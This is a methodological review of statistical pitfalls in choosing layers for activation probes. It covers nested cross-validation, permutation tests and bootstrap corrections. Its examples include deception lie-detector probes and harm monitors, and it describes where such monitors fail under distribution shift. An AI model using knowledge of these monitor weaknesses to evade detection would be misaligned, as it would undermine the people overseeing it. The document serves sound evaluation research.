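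Choosing between the two rules after seeing this table would also be selecting on the evaluation data. Mishra and colleagues kept their stated rule and reported the other as a sensitivity check. They used the same rule to tune the text classifiers they compared with the probes, so neither method had a more favourable way of breaking ties.

### Settling choices on one model and confirming them on another

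Researchers often make choices informally, by trying several variants on one model and keeping what works. Nested cross-validation can't account for this unless the search includes those variants. An alternative is to make all the choices on a development model, write them down, then run the frozen procedure once on a different model and report that model's score.

Researchers should usually fix the rule for choosing a layer rather than the layer number. Lee and colleagues found that the best layers were 12 to 14 for Llama-3.1-8B and 14 to 16 for Mistral-7B, depending on the dataset. For Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers instead of 32, the best layer was always 18. Using Llama's best layer for Qwen would have missed Qwen's peak, but the rule "choose the layer by five-fold cross-validation on the training data" works for any model.

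A comparison of token pooling methods is a small example of such a check. McKenzie and colleagues rejected last-token pooling for high-stakes probes on Llama-3.3-70B. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* later compared pooling methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On real conversations, the three probes that used every token scored 0.774, 0.755 and 0.737, and the two last-token probes scored 0.687 and 0.686. This supports the earlier choice, although the conversations came from one of the datasets McKenzie and colleagues had used.

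The choice of pooling method held across two models for one concept, but it didn't carry over to sycophancy. There, the best probe on new data was a last-token probe, with an AUROC of 0.879, and the two that averaged over tokens came last. The training replies follow a template and differ mainly in their final words, so averaging dilutes the signal.

New prompts are better than a new model for removing selection optimism, because luck in the choice of prompts can carry over from one model to another. Using both new prompts and a new model is better still.

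The same principle applies within a single study. Mishra and colleagues needed a list of words that typically open a refusal, such as "Sorry". Before computing any harm detection results, they compared three lists on one set of prompts and kept the one that best predicted each model's own refusals. Their main detection results come from a different set of prompts.

### Using several layers at once

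A probe that combines layers doesn't need to pick a single winner. One way to do this is to learn a weight for each layer:

$$a_{\text{mix}} = \sum_{l=1}^{32} \alpha_l\, x^{\,l}, \qquad \alpha_l = \frac{e^{w_l}}{\sum_{k} e^{w_k}},$$

where $x^{\,l}$ is the activation after layer $l$. Training adjusts the 32 numbers $w_l$ together with the probe's own weights. The $\alpha_l$ are positive and add up to 1, so the probe can concentrate on one layer or spread its attention over many. Because the training data determine the weights, the evaluation data have no influence on which layers count.

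CLAP, a method from 2025, goes further by letting the weights depend on the input. It treats the activations from successive layers as a sequence and passes them through a small transformer. Lee and colleagues compared it with their own, much simpler method, LayerMix, which works as follows:

1. Score every layer by five-fold cross-validation on the training data.
2. Keep the five layers with the highest AUROC.
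3. Fit a separate logistic regression probe at each of the five layers on all the training data.
4. Average the five predicted probabilities.

For a model with 32 layers, this takes 165 fits, only four more than choosing one layer by cross-validation. The five layers are usually adjacent, such as layers 17 to 21 for Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the three models.

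| Method | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-Dialogue | FaithDial | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer | 0.924 | 0.954 | 0.946 | 0.941 |
| Best single layer, chosen after the fact | 0.940 | 0.961 | 0.954 | 0.952 |
| Average of all layers | 0.916 | 0.957 | 0.958 | 0.944 |
| CLAP | 0.896 | 0.953 | 0.935 | 0.928 |
| LayerMix | 0.942 | 0.962 | 0.957 | 0.954 |

LayerMix matches the best single layer without using the evaluation data to find it. Its average lead is only 0.002, with a range of 0 to 0.005 across pairs of model and dataset. A small gain makes sense because neighbouring layers contain similar information. If the five probes' errors on an example had a pairwise correlation of 0.9, averaging them would reduce their variance by only 8%.

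The comparison slightly favors the best single layer over LayerMix, because only the single layer's score benefits from selection optimism. Across a wider set of 25 models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, LayerMix equalled or beat the best single layer in 72 of 75 cases. In the other three, all on TruthfulQA, LayerMix was behind by 0.001.

Lee and colleagues ran a nested check with five outer and three inner folds and estimated the optimistic bias at no more than 0.010. That is small compared with an AUROC of 0.954, but it is five times LayerMix's 0.002 lead over the best single layer and most of its 0.013 lead over the middle layer. The bias is probably well below this limit because LayerMix already chose its layers inside the training folds, but the check is not precise enough to confirm the 0.002 gain. The results support using LayerMix as a safe substitute for picking the best layer,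 but are weaker evidence that combining layers improves detection.

The comparison with CLAP is less informative. CLAP trailed in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but it trained on two-thirds of the data in each fold, while the other methods trained on four-fifths. Its designers also intended it for text that the model generates itself, not for the ready-made answers in these datasets.

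Averaging over all layers avoids having to choose one, but the results vary. It was the best method in the table on FaithDial and worse than the middle layer on TruthfulQA. Mishra and colleagues found a larger disadvantage for a harm monitor that compares each activation with the average harmful and harmless activations, then averages the result over all layers. With 2,000 training examples per class, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.65 on reworded prompts, compared with 0.741 for a difference-of-means direction at one selected layer and 0.806 for logistic regression at that layer. Part of the gap between the monitor and the difference-of-means direction may come from how the monitor measures similarity.

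### Choices that remain

Combining layers avoids the choice of a single layer but introduces other choices. LayerMix requires choosing how many layers to keep, although using three, five or seven changed the AUROC by at most 0.002. The strength of the penalty mattered much more. For the best single layer in instruction-tuned models, changing from a common default to a much stronger penalty raised the average AUROC from 0.935 to 0.957, a gain 11 times LayerMix's lead over the best single layer. A researcher who chooses the penalty on the evaluation data can therefore reintroduce the bias that layer selection was designed to remove. Unless the penalty and the number of layers were fixed beforehand, the researcher has to choose them on the inner folds, along with the layers.

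The same applies to token position, pooling, the set of eligible layers and the kind of probe. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* chose its layer without the evaluation data, but then compared five probes on each evaluation dataset and named the best. On the 2,984 real conversations, this choice could inflate the top score by at most about 0.01, and probably by much less, because the probes' scores were well separated. One of the deception datasets has only 54 examples, so its top score of 0.992 and its ranking of the probes deserve more caution.

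McKenzie and colleagues made this choice on separate development data. They selected the probe with learned attention weights because it had the highest average AUROC on that data, and used it for the rest of their experiments. Another of their probes, which gives more weight to the highest-scoring tokens, did slightly better on the test sets, but they didn't switch to it. They also used development data to choose the prompts for the language models they compared with the probes, so they tuned both methods without using the test results.

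## When the validation data differ from the target

Researchers often train probes on simple pairs of examples, such as true and false statements about cities, because these are easy to label. But they may want to use the probe for something else, such as catching lies in long conversations. The layer that works best on held-out statements about cities may work badly on conversations.

Suppose layer 5 has a true AUROC of 1.00 on the training kind of data and 0.60 on the target, while layer 20 has 0.99 and 0.90. If $\theta_l^{T}$ is layer $l$'s true AUROC on the target and $v$ is the layer that wins on the validation data, the researcher loses

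$$\max_l \theta_l^{T} - \theta_v^{T},$$

which is 0.30 here. More validation data of the same kind would only make the choice of layer 5 more certain. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* argues that choosing the layer on training data cannot bias scores on its evaluation sets. That is correct, because the 0.60 would be an unbiased score for layer 5, but it doesn't make layer 5 a good choice.

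### Layers that look alike until the data change

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) tested probes that predict whether a model's answer is reliable in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*. Their score is 1 for the best possible ranking of answers and 0 for a random one. When the training and test data came from the same dataset, a middle-layer probe scored 0.58 and a last-layer probe 0.52. When the training data came only from a different task, such as summarisation instead of question answering, the scores fell to 0.25 and −0.05, widening the gap between the two layers from 0.06 to 0.30. Most layers did about equally well on familiar data, but the scores of the early and final ones fell much more on unfamiliar data. These probes were small nonlinear networks, so the sizes of the gaps may not carry over to linear probes.

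Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, provide similar evidence for linear probes. They trained logistic regression probes to detect unanswerable questions on four core datasets. Two contain math problems with missing information, one contains passages that lack the answer, and one contains questions nobody can answer, such as whether people invented or discovered mathematics. For each model, they first used the single layer with the highest within-dataset AUROC, averaged over the four datasets, then tried each training dataset's own best layer. For Gemma 4 12B, switching to these separate layers raised the average within-dataset AUROC from 0.962 to about 0.964, but lowered the average AUROC on the other datasets from 0.808 to 0.720.

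### A validation rule that picked layers 4 and 5

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, compared eight earlier probes with a new one on Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers. Their rule was to use the earliest layer with the highest AUROC on validation data held out from the probe's own training set. For two probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues designed in 2025, the rule selected layers 4 and 5. Von Klinski and colleagues instead used layers 22 and 36, which did best on a set of deceptive role-play conversations, and printed the scores for both choices.

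In the persona tests, the model answers factual questions either as a helpful assistant or as a character who denies the facts, such as a flat-earther. With "own prompts", each answer follows the system prompt that produced it, so the label can be inferred from the prompt. With a "shared prompt", true and false answers both follow the character's prompt. In each of the other tests, the false answer has a property that usually accompanies truth. Either the model assigns it a higher probability, the character believes it, or it obeys a formatting instruction. True answers are the positive examples.

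| Probe and layer | Own prompts | Shared prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest or dishonest instruction, layer 4 | 0.645 | 0.472 | 0.493 | 0.551 | 0.520 |
| Honest or dishonest instruction, layer 22 | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", layer 5 | 0.470 | 0.474 | 0.409 | 0.292 | 0.505 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", layer 36 | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
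| Factual statements in chat format, layer 20 | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| New probe, layer 20 | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Von Klinski and colleagues don't explain why the rule chose such early layers, but the training data suggest a reason for the instruction probe. Its examples are the same factual statements after an instruction to be either honest or dishonest, so the probe only has to detect which instruction came before. A few layers of attention could be enough for that, as they were in Kumar's data. If the validation AUROC first reached its maximum at layer 4, the rule would have chosen that layer, because it takes the earliest one with the maximum. The other probe is the difference between the activations for "Yes" and "No" after one question, and they don't explain what its validation data were.

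The role-play data come from a dataset that Pacchiardi and colleagues published in 2023. Von Klinski and colleagues made the evaluation sets themselves, with new questions for 15 characters in one test and simple number problems in the other three. They don't report checking for questions that appear in both the role-play data and the evaluation sets, but substantial overlap is unlikely. Choosing layers 22 and 36 on the role-play data therefore adds no selection optimism to the scores in the table.

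Abandoning the usual rule could still have introduced some bias. Von Klinski and colleagues say they switched because the selected layers were so early, which they could see without any evaluation scores. If they had switched because the evaluation scores were poor, they would have been choosing between two layers on the evaluation data. They report the scores for both layers, so readers can check whether the choice matters. Even if each probe were given the higher of its two scores on every test, the new probe would still score higher on all of them, with the closest result being 1.000 against 0.956.

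The paper describes the switch to later layers as an advantage for the two older probes, but the later layers scored higher in only five of the ten comparisons. Their scores were further from 0.5 in all ten, so the signal was stronger but often ranked the answers the wrong way round. With the later layer, the instruction probe improved from 0.645 to 0.862 on data where each answer had its own prompt, and got slightly worse where the answers shared one. The role-play data may have favored a layer that detects deceptive contexts, which would help only when the context reveals the label.

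Choosing a better layer also can't make up for unsuitable training data. The last two probes in the table both use layer 20 and share most of their training data, but the new one was also trained on questions where the system prompt calls for the wrong answer. Its AUROC on the compliance test was 1.000, while the other probe's was 0.105. Leaving out the new probe's one extra topic, chemical symbols, made almost no difference, so the added questions probably caused the improvement.

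### A development set of the target kind

The most direct solution is to choose the layer on a small labelled set of target examples and exclude that set from the reported scores. The role-play data were meant for this purpose, although they resembled some of the tests more than others.

A validation set of target examples, like an ordinary validation set, can be small and still rule out bad layers. If two layers had true AUROCs of 0.645 and 0.862, like layers 4 and 22 in the first column, the worse layer would score higher on 50 positive and 50 negative target examples less than one time in 1,000, even if the errors in their scores were independent.

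Every probe in a comparison should use the same development set. If only one probe uses it, its higher score might come from a better-chosen layer. For lie detection, the development and evaluation examples should at least have different questions, and they should also have different characters if the claim is that the probe works on new characters.

The role-play result also shows that the development set should not contain a cue that reveals the label if only some of the target data share that cue. A researcher who wants a probe to detect falsehood under a fixed prompt should choose the layer using true and false answers to the same prompt.

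### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Sometimes there are no labelled target examples, or the target is whatever users happen to send. A researcher with several datasets can then choose the layer that transfers best among them. With four datasets and 32 layers, the procedure is as follows:

1. Set one dataset aside for the final score.
2. Leave out each of the other three in turn. At every layer, train a probe on the remaining two and score it on the one left out.
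3. Average the three AUROCs for each layer and pick the highest.
4. Train a probe at that layer on all three datasets and score it on the one set aside in step 1.

This takes 97 fits, or 388 if the procedure is repeated with each dataset in step 1. It is nested cross-validation with whole datasets as folds, and it favors layers whose probes work on datasets they weren't trained on. However, each choice of layer depends on only three scores, so one unusual dataset can change the result.

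The datasets also have to differ from one another in roughly the way the target will differ from them. Kamiński and colleagues found that this can fail even for datasets from separate research groups. They used two collections of answerable and unanswerable questions. In both, the answerable questions came from ordinary quiz datasets, while the unanswerable ones were written separately. A classifier that used only word frequencies had an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.91 when trained on either collection and tested on the other. Choosing a layer by training on one collection and validating on the other would therefore favor a layer that detects the style of question.

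In another analysis, Kamiński and colleagues trained a probe on all but one kind of unanswerable question, tested it at every layer on the remaining kind, and reported the results from the best layer. They chose the layer using the evaluation data, which is legitimate here because they labelled the results as optimistic upper bounds.

### What an upper bound can prove

On average, the highest score over all layers is at least as high as the best layer's true AUROC on the target. If that score is low, no layer transfers well, and choosing the layer on the evaluation data cannot have caused the low score. For Granite 4.1 8B, the best layer scored 0.665 on math problems when the probe had trained only on the other kinds of problems, while probes trained and tested on the same dataset averaged 0.949. This is good evidence that, for this model and training data, probes transfer weakly to math.

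Kamiński and colleagues argue that picking the best layer can only inflate transfer, so it cannot create the weak transfer they report. This is valid for their upper bounds, but their weakest transfer results between datasets use a common layer for each model, chosen for its average AUROC within the datasets. Another layer might transfer much better, so this choice can create weak transfer.

The paper's results show that transfer between datasets depends on the common layer. At the common layer for the four core datasets, probes transferred between math problems and passages with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.94. Adding two datasets moved the common layer in three of the six models, for example from layer 20 to 29 in Qwen3.5-9B. At the new layers, AUROCs for the same pairs of datasets ranged from 0.38 to 0.94.

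They also support the argument by noting that their weakest headline AUROC, 0.686, remains significant after a correction for the number of layers. That score comes from a different experiment, with probes trained on multi-turn conversations. Its significance shows that those probes detected something, but not whether another layer would have improved transfer between datasets.

Reporting the highest AUROC over all layers for each pair of training and test datasets would show whether the choice of layer explains the weak transfer. If probes trained on unanswerable questions still scored near 0.5 on math problems at their best layer, the transfer would be weak at every layer.

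For conversations, they did report the best layer's score. Probes trained on single questions had to detect whether a user had revealed enough information to complete a task. In three of the four models, the probes scored between 0.20 and 0.55 at middle and late layers, but the best layer in all four scored between 0.774 and 0.845. The best layers were among the first one or two, where the signal may be superficial, since a turn's relative position in the conversation predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.934. The results support the claim that probes fail on conversations at the layers where they work best on single questions, but not that they fail at every layer.

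### When the direction of the bias helps

An upward bias is excusable when the inflated score counts against the researcher's claim. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) used probes to predict whether Qwen3-Coder-30B had judged its own programs correctly. They trained on programs in one language, tested on another, and chose each layer without using the test language. The average AUROC of an ordinary probe fell from 0.761 to 0.668, while that of a probe restricted to six directions that control the model's verdict fell only from 0.758 to 0.728.

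Even when the ordinary probe used its best layer on the new language's data, most layers of the restricted probe beat it in 13 of 18 comparisons. Selection favored the ordinary probe, which the paper argues against, because it could use any layer while the restricted probe had only six to choose from. This makes the restricted probe's lead more convincing, although the other five comparisons were less favorable and the 18 were not independent.

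Kumar tested whether a poor choice of layer explained why deception probes failed on other datasets, by retraining them at the layer that was best for probes trained on the target dataset. The average AUROC fell from 0.711 to 0.663 for the 12B model and from 0.602 to 0.574 for the 27B model, and Kumar concluded that layer mismatch was not the main cause. But the best layer for a probe trained on the target need not be best for a probe trained elsewhere, and the lower averages show that it often wasn't. Ruling out layer choice requires an upper bound, which Kumar could have found by trying every layer. The starting averages of 0.711 and 0.602 are also puzzling, because the transfer scores they should reproduce average only 0.575 and 0.418.

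The direction of the bias is harder to judge when a claim depends on the difference between two scores. Kamiński and colleagues decided in advance to count a model as representing the kinds of unanswerability separately if AUROC fell by at least 0.20 between datasets, or if the average transfer score was at most 0.65. Four of six models met this rule at the common layer, and all six did when the layer was chosen separately on each training dataset. The second method prevents optimism about transfer by keeping target labels out of the choice, but it favors the layer with the highest score on the training dataset, even if another layer would transfer better. It therefore tends to make the fall in AUROC larger, which favors the conclusion that the representations are separate.

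## Testing and correcting a best-layer result

If a researcher has already picked the layer on the evaluation data and has no other labelled examples, a permutation test can still show whether the best layer's AUROC is higher than a search over layers would produce by chance. A bootstrap can estimate how much the search inflated that AUROC. Both require every layer's activations, or at least every layer's score for each example, so a reader who has only the published maximum can't run either.

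### A permutation test that repeats the search

The test compares the best AUROC with a null distribution, which is the set of scores that the same procedure produces when there is no signal. Shuffling the labels removes the signal and leaves the activations as they were. Suppose the data are 500 pairs, each with a true and a false version of a statement, and the researcher reported the highest of 32 cross-validated AUROCs. The steps are:

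1. Record the reported maximum, $A_{\text{obs}}$.
2. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap its two labels.
3. With these shuffled labels, refit the probes at all 32 layers, repeat the cross-validation and record the highest AUROC, $A_b$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 $B$ times, with new coin tosses each time.
5. Compute

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : A_b \ge A_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}.$$

If 12 of 999 shuffles give a maximum AUROC at least as high as the reported one, $p$ is (12 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.013. The added 1 counts the real labels, which would be another random labelling if there were no signal. Every shuffled maximum also comes from a search over 32 layers, so the search gives the real labels no advantage.

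Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, ran this test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, with 45 pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". The probe was the main direction along which the activations of paired statements differ. The best of 29 layers had an AUROC of 0.938. Over 200 shuffles, the best layer averaged 0.588, and its 95th percentile was 0.664. No shuffle reached 0.938, so $p$ was 1/201, or about 0.005. So with only 45 pairs, picking the best layer could raise AUROC almost 0.09 above chance even when there was no real signal.

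On a harder set of 250 pairs, the AUROC was only 0.638, but $p$ was again 0.005, the smallest value that 200 shuffles can produce. The p-value therefore doesn't measure how well a probe works. *Voxel-Based Dose–Toxicity Modeling for Predicting Post-Radiotherapy Toxicity*, a review of a similar problem in medical imaging, cites a recommendation of about 1,000 permutations and gives the corresponding minimum p-value as about 0.001.

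The shuffle has to preserve the way labels are grouped in the data. Swapping labels within pairs keeps one true and one false statement in each pair. If the data instead contain ten rewordings of each prompt, all with the same label, the researcher should shuffle labels between whole prompts. Shuffling individual rows would treat the rewordings as independent examples, which makes the best-layer AUROCs from the shuffled labels too low and the p-value too small.

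Each shuffle also has to be the same at every layer. Neighbouring layers tend to make similar errors, and a common shuffle preserves that similarity. With a separate shuffle for each layer, the null distribution would resemble the best of 32 independent scores, which tends to be higher than the best of 32 correlated scores, so the test would miss real signals.

Testing the best layer's AUROC requires a null distribution for the highest AUROC across all layers. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) studied a similar search, in which researchers compare two networks by their most similar pair of layers. On random data, the highest similarity rose as the number of layers in each network went from 2 to 128. It still rose when they corrected each pair of layers separately before taking the maximum. The rise disappeared only when they shuffled the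 data, repeated the whole search, and compared the original maximum with the maxima from the shuffled data. They trace this method to Westfall and Young (1993).

Refitting the probes after each shuffle matters when the examples whose labels are shuffled also train the probes, as in cross-validation. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, compared two tests on simulated data with no signal, where a test at the 5% level should give a false positive at most 5% of the time. A test that resampled the examples but kept the fitted probes gave false positives in up to 8.7% of runs. A permutation test that refitted the probes gave them in 2.0% to 2.5%. If the probes were trained on entirely separate data, the researcher can keep them fixed and shuffle only the evaluation labels.

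Refitting can be slow. Lee and colleagues reported taking about 30 seconds to cross-validate all layers, and at that speed 999 shuffles would take more than eight hours. Braun avoids refitting by using ridge regression, a linear probe fitted by least squares with a penalty on large weights. Its held-out predictions equal a fixed matrix multiplied by the labels, so each new shuffle needs only one multiplication. After 6.5 seconds of preparation, 2,000 shuffles took 2.4 seconds, compared with a projected 1.9 hours for refitting.

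### Why Bonferroni and Holm are stricter

The Bonferroni correction tests each layer separately and divides the significance level by the number of layers. With 32 layers and a significance level of 0.05, a layer's p-value has to be below 0.05/32, or about 0.0016. Holm's method sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/32, the next with 0.05/31 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that misses its threshold. It can find a larger number of significant layers than Bonferroni, but the threshold for the best layer is the same under both.

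Bonferroni ignores the correlation between layers, while the permutation test accounts for it. Suppose 32 layers are scored on 50 positive and 50 negative examples. Bonferroni then requires an AUROC of about 0.671 for significance at the 5% level. The permutation test would require the same score if the layers' errors were independent, but only about 0.630 if they were correlated at 0.9, because the best of several similar scores is usually lower than the best of several unrelated ones. At that correlation, Bonferroni would give a false positive less than 1% of the time instead of 5%, and it would miss real signals that score between 0.630 and 0.671.

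*Multiple comparison correction methods for whole-body magnetic resonance imaging* describes Bonferroni thresholds for correlated measurements as valid but extremely stringent. A result that meets such a threshold, such as Kamiński and colleagues' AUROC of 0.686, can't be dismissed as a product of the search alone.

Bonferroni and Holm also require more shuffles if the layers' p-values come from permutations. With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value for one layer is 1/201. Multiplying it by Vicidomini's 29 layers gives 0.14, so even a perfect probe would fail at the 0.05 level. No layer can pass with fewer than 579 shuffles.

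### What a small p-value leaves open

A small p-value from the permutation test is evidence that at least one layer has some signal. Vicidomini's 0.938 is still biased upward, because it is the highest of 29 scores. Subtracting the 0.088 that the search added on shuffled labels would overcorrect, because scores near 1 vary less. With 45 examples per class, the standard error is about 0.027 at an AUROC of 0.938 and 0.061 at 0.5.

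The test also doesn't show which layer is best. The researcher can compare every layer with the 95th percentile of the shuffled maxima, 0.664 here, and conclude that each layer above it has some signal. But if layers 15 and 16 both exceed 0.664, that is no evidence that layer 16 is better.

In *One Mistake, Three Layers*, Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026) used linear probes on Boltz-1, a network that predicts how proteins and other molecules fit together, to detect which parts of a protein line a pocket where a drug could bind. They wanted to find the onset, the first of the network's 48 blocks at which a probe can detect the pocket. The obvious rule is to take the first block whose score exceeds a threshold set using shuffled labels, perhaps requiring the next few blocks to exceed it too.

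The rule was tested on synthetic data with 65 stages and a signal that began at stage 20. When the signal was weak and neighbouring stages had a correlation of 0.9, requiring three consecutive stages above the threshold put the onset at stage 1, because correlated noise had pushed three neighbours over the threshold together. Requiring five stages correctly put the onset at stage 20, but the bootstrap interval still ran from stage 0 to stage 22.

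They then measured how often each rule detects an onset in Boltz-1 when there is none. They shuffled the labels within each protein 100 times, each time using the same shuffle at all 48 blocks.

| Blocks required above the threshold | Shuffled curves with a false onset |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 70% |
| 3 in a row | 12–17% |
| 5 in a row | 4–7% |

Using the same shuffle for every layer is even more important here than for the maximum. Separate shuffles would break up the runs of high scores that correlation between layers creates, so they would make the three-block rule look much less prone to false positives than it is.

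The five-block rule controls false onsets, but it didn't locate where the signal begins in Boltz-1. The real scores exceeded the threshold at every block, so the onset was the first block for all four groups of proteins. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues report this result as uninformative. They also warn that a weaker signal crosses a threshold later than a stronger one that begins at the same depth, so a concept with a later onset may only be harder to detect. Because their rule concerns where a signal begins, a claim about where it peaks would need its own test.

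### Random directions and the choice of null

Shuffled labels are the wrong comparison for some conclusions. For example, in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, Yen (2026) changed a year in each of several biographies, then asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to split them into short factual claims and correct any errors it noticed. The model restored the true year from memory in 108 claims and copied the false one in 62. Yen tested whether a probe could tell these apart after training only on NQ-Swap, a question-answering dataset in which the passage contradicts what the model knows. Success would suggest that the model handles both kinds of conflict in the same way.

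Layer 28 had the highest AUROC of the 21 layers, 0.98. The permutation test, with 2,000 shuffles of the evaluation labels, gave $p$ = 0.0005, the lowest value possible with that many shuffles. Yen then scored 1,000 random directions on the same claims. At layer 28, the middle 95% of their AUROCs fell between 0.09 and 0.91.

With 108 and 62 independent examples, 95% of uninformative directions would score between about 0.41 and 0.59 from sampling error alone. The much wider observed range means that the activations for the two groups of claims differ so broadly that almost any direction separates them, with one group or the other scoring higher. Probes trained directly on the claims scored between 0.98 and 1.00 at every layer. The permutation test therefore correctly detected a relationship between the scores and the labels, but that relationship was almost guaranteed. The transferred probe's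 0.91 at layer 19 is below the 97.5th percentile for random directions at that layer, which is 0.92.

A researcher can randomise the labels or the probe, and the conclusion depends on which.

| What the researcher randomises | What a small p-value supports |
|---|---|
| Evaluation labels, with the probes fixed | Some layer's scores are related to the labels |
| All labels, with the probes refitted | The procedure can find the label, or something that accompanies it, at some layer |
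| The probe's direction | The probe separates the examples better than an arbitrary direction |
| Labels in the probe's training data | What the probe learned from those labels helps on the new examples |

Yen also tried the last of these, using 30 probes trained on NQ-Swap with shuffled labels. The real probe scored above the 95% range of the shuffled-label probes at four layers, but above the 95% range of the random directions only at layer 28. Showing that a probe has transferred a concept requires at least the comparison with random directions, since a direction chosen without using the concept can't have transferred it.

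Whether layer 28 is significant depends on how the random directions are drawn. Yen drew 2,000 new directions in each of three ways and applied Holm's correction over the 21 layers. Layer 28 was significant when every direction was equally likely ($p$ = 0.02) and when the directions followed the variation in the NQ-Swap activations ($p$ = 0.01). When they followed the variation in the claims' own activations, they separated the claims more strongly, and layer 28 was no longer significant ($p$ = 0.15). The last version is the most demanding and seems the most relevant, because it allows for the possibility that the probe merely picked up a direction along which these claims vary a lot. The evidence for transfer is therefore weak even at the best layer.

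Yen's correction treats the layers separately. An alternative is to choose one random direction per layer, record the highest AUROC over the layers, and repeat this many times. These maximum AUROCs are directly comparable with a best-layer score, and this comparison was missing from the studies of evaluation awareness.

### Estimating the score without the optimism

Tsamardinos, Greasidou and colleagues (2017), in *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation*, estimate the performance of a selected option without training any new models. For a probe, the method starts from a table with one row per example and one column per layer, containing the scores that the probes gave to examples they hadn't trained on. With 200 test examples and 32 layers, it works as follows:

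1. Draw 200 examples at random with replacement. About 126 different examples will appear, some more than once, and about 74 will be left over.
2. Compute every layer's AUROC on the drawn examples and pick the highest.
3. Compute that layer's AUROC on the examples left over.
4. Repeat this several hundred times and average the results of step 3.

Each repeat uses different examples to choose the layer and to score it, so the score has no selection optimism. The average tends to be slightly too low, because choosing a layer on 126 examples is less reliable than choosing it on 200. If the layers are about equally good, this hardly matters. In tests on simulated and real data, Tsamardinos and colleagues found that the method estimated the bias about as accurately as nested cross-validation, with far less computation.

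The table has to include every option the researcher compared. If the search covered two pooling methods at each of 32 layers, the table needs 64 columns. Each resample has to keep related examples together by drawing a prompt with all its rewordings.

If the scores come from cross-validation, each fold's probe may produce them on a different scale. *Confidence Interval Estimation of Predictive Performance in the Context of AutoML* (2024) describes a variant that avoids this problem by resampling whole folds. The variant uses a table with one AUROC for each fold and layer. With five folds, a resample leaves out only one or two folds on average, so the estimate is rather coarse.

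The spread of winning layers across the resamples also provides a rough check on the peak's location, as it does across repeated splits.

Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2009), in *A bias correction for the minimum error rate in cross-validation*, proposed a simpler correction that needs only each fold's results. For AUROC, the estimated optimism is

$$\widehat{\text{optimism}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[A_k(\hat l_k) - A_k(\hat l)\big],$$

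where $A_k(l)$ is layer $l$'s AUROC in fold $k$, $\hat l$ is the best layer overall and $\hat l_k$ is the best layer in fold $k$ alone. Suppose layer 14 has the highest average, 0.90, and the best layers in five separate folds score 0.93, 0.91, 0.94, 0.92 and 0.95. Those average 0.93, so the estimated optimism is 0.03 and the corrected AUROC is 0.87.

Tibshirani and Tibshirani tested the correction on gene-expression data from 128 tissue samples, half of them reserved for testing. It raised the lowest cross-validated error from 4.7% to 7.4%, close to the 8% error on the test samples, but it often overcorrected in simulations. On 40 samples with no signal, where the true error was 50%, the lowest ten-fold cross-validated error of a nearest-neighbour classifier averaged 43.0%, and the correction raised this to 57.7%. With five folds, the corrected average was 52.4%.

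They suggest that folds of only four samples made the classifier erratic, but simple arithmetic predicts much of the excess. Each fold contains $1/K$ of the examples, so its sampling errors are about $\sqrt K$ times as large as those of the overall average. If all layers are equally good, the best layer within a fold is therefore too high by about $\sqrt K$ times the true optimism. The overall winner is too high by the optimism itself, so the formula gives

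$$\widehat{\text{optimism}} \approx (\sqrt K - 1)\times \text{optimism}.$$

This correction subtracts 1.24 times the right amount with five folds and 2.16 times with ten. In the nearest-neighbour simulations, the ratios were about 1.3 and 2.1. Because the correction is never negative, it can also subtract from a result that has almost no bias. The bootstrap is better if the individual scores are available. Tsamardinos and colleagues likewise found that the bootstrap estimated the bias more accurately than this formula.

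Comparisons of models raise a slightly different problem, because deeper models have more layers to search. Gröger and colleagues rescale each maximum using its own null distribution. If $\tau$ is the 95th percentile of the shuffled maxima, the rescaled score for AUROC would be

$$\max\left(\frac{A_{\text{obs}} - \tau}{1 - \tau},\; 0\right).$$

For Vicidomini's pairs, this is (0.938 − 0.664)/(1 − 0.664), or about 0.82. The rescaled score is not an AUROC or an unbiased estimate of one, but a deeper model needs a higher best-layer AUROC to get the same score. In their own comparison of vision and language models, rescaling reduced the correlation between one similarity measure and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for a measure based on which examples are nearest to each other stayed near 0.85. Rescaling also corrected for the networks' width, so the search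 over layers can't account for the whole fall.

### Confidence intervals at the winning layer

Researchers often report an ordinary 95% confidence interval for the best layer's AUROC. This interval is too high because it is centred on a score inflated by choosing the layer on the evaluation data, and its width is not adjusted for that selection.

If 32 layers have the same true AUROC, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with the same standard deviation, an ordinary 95% interval for the highest-scoring layer contains the true value only about 44% of the time. If the errors instead have a correlation of 0.9, the interval contains the true value about 91% of the time, and nearly all the intervals that miss it are too high. A bootstrap that resamples the examples but keeps the selected layer fixed has the same fault.

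Repeating the layer selection in every resample gives a better confidence interval. Tsamardinos and colleagues take the middle 95% of the scores from step 3 of their bootstrap. On real data, their intervals contained the true performance about as often as they should, or somewhat more often.

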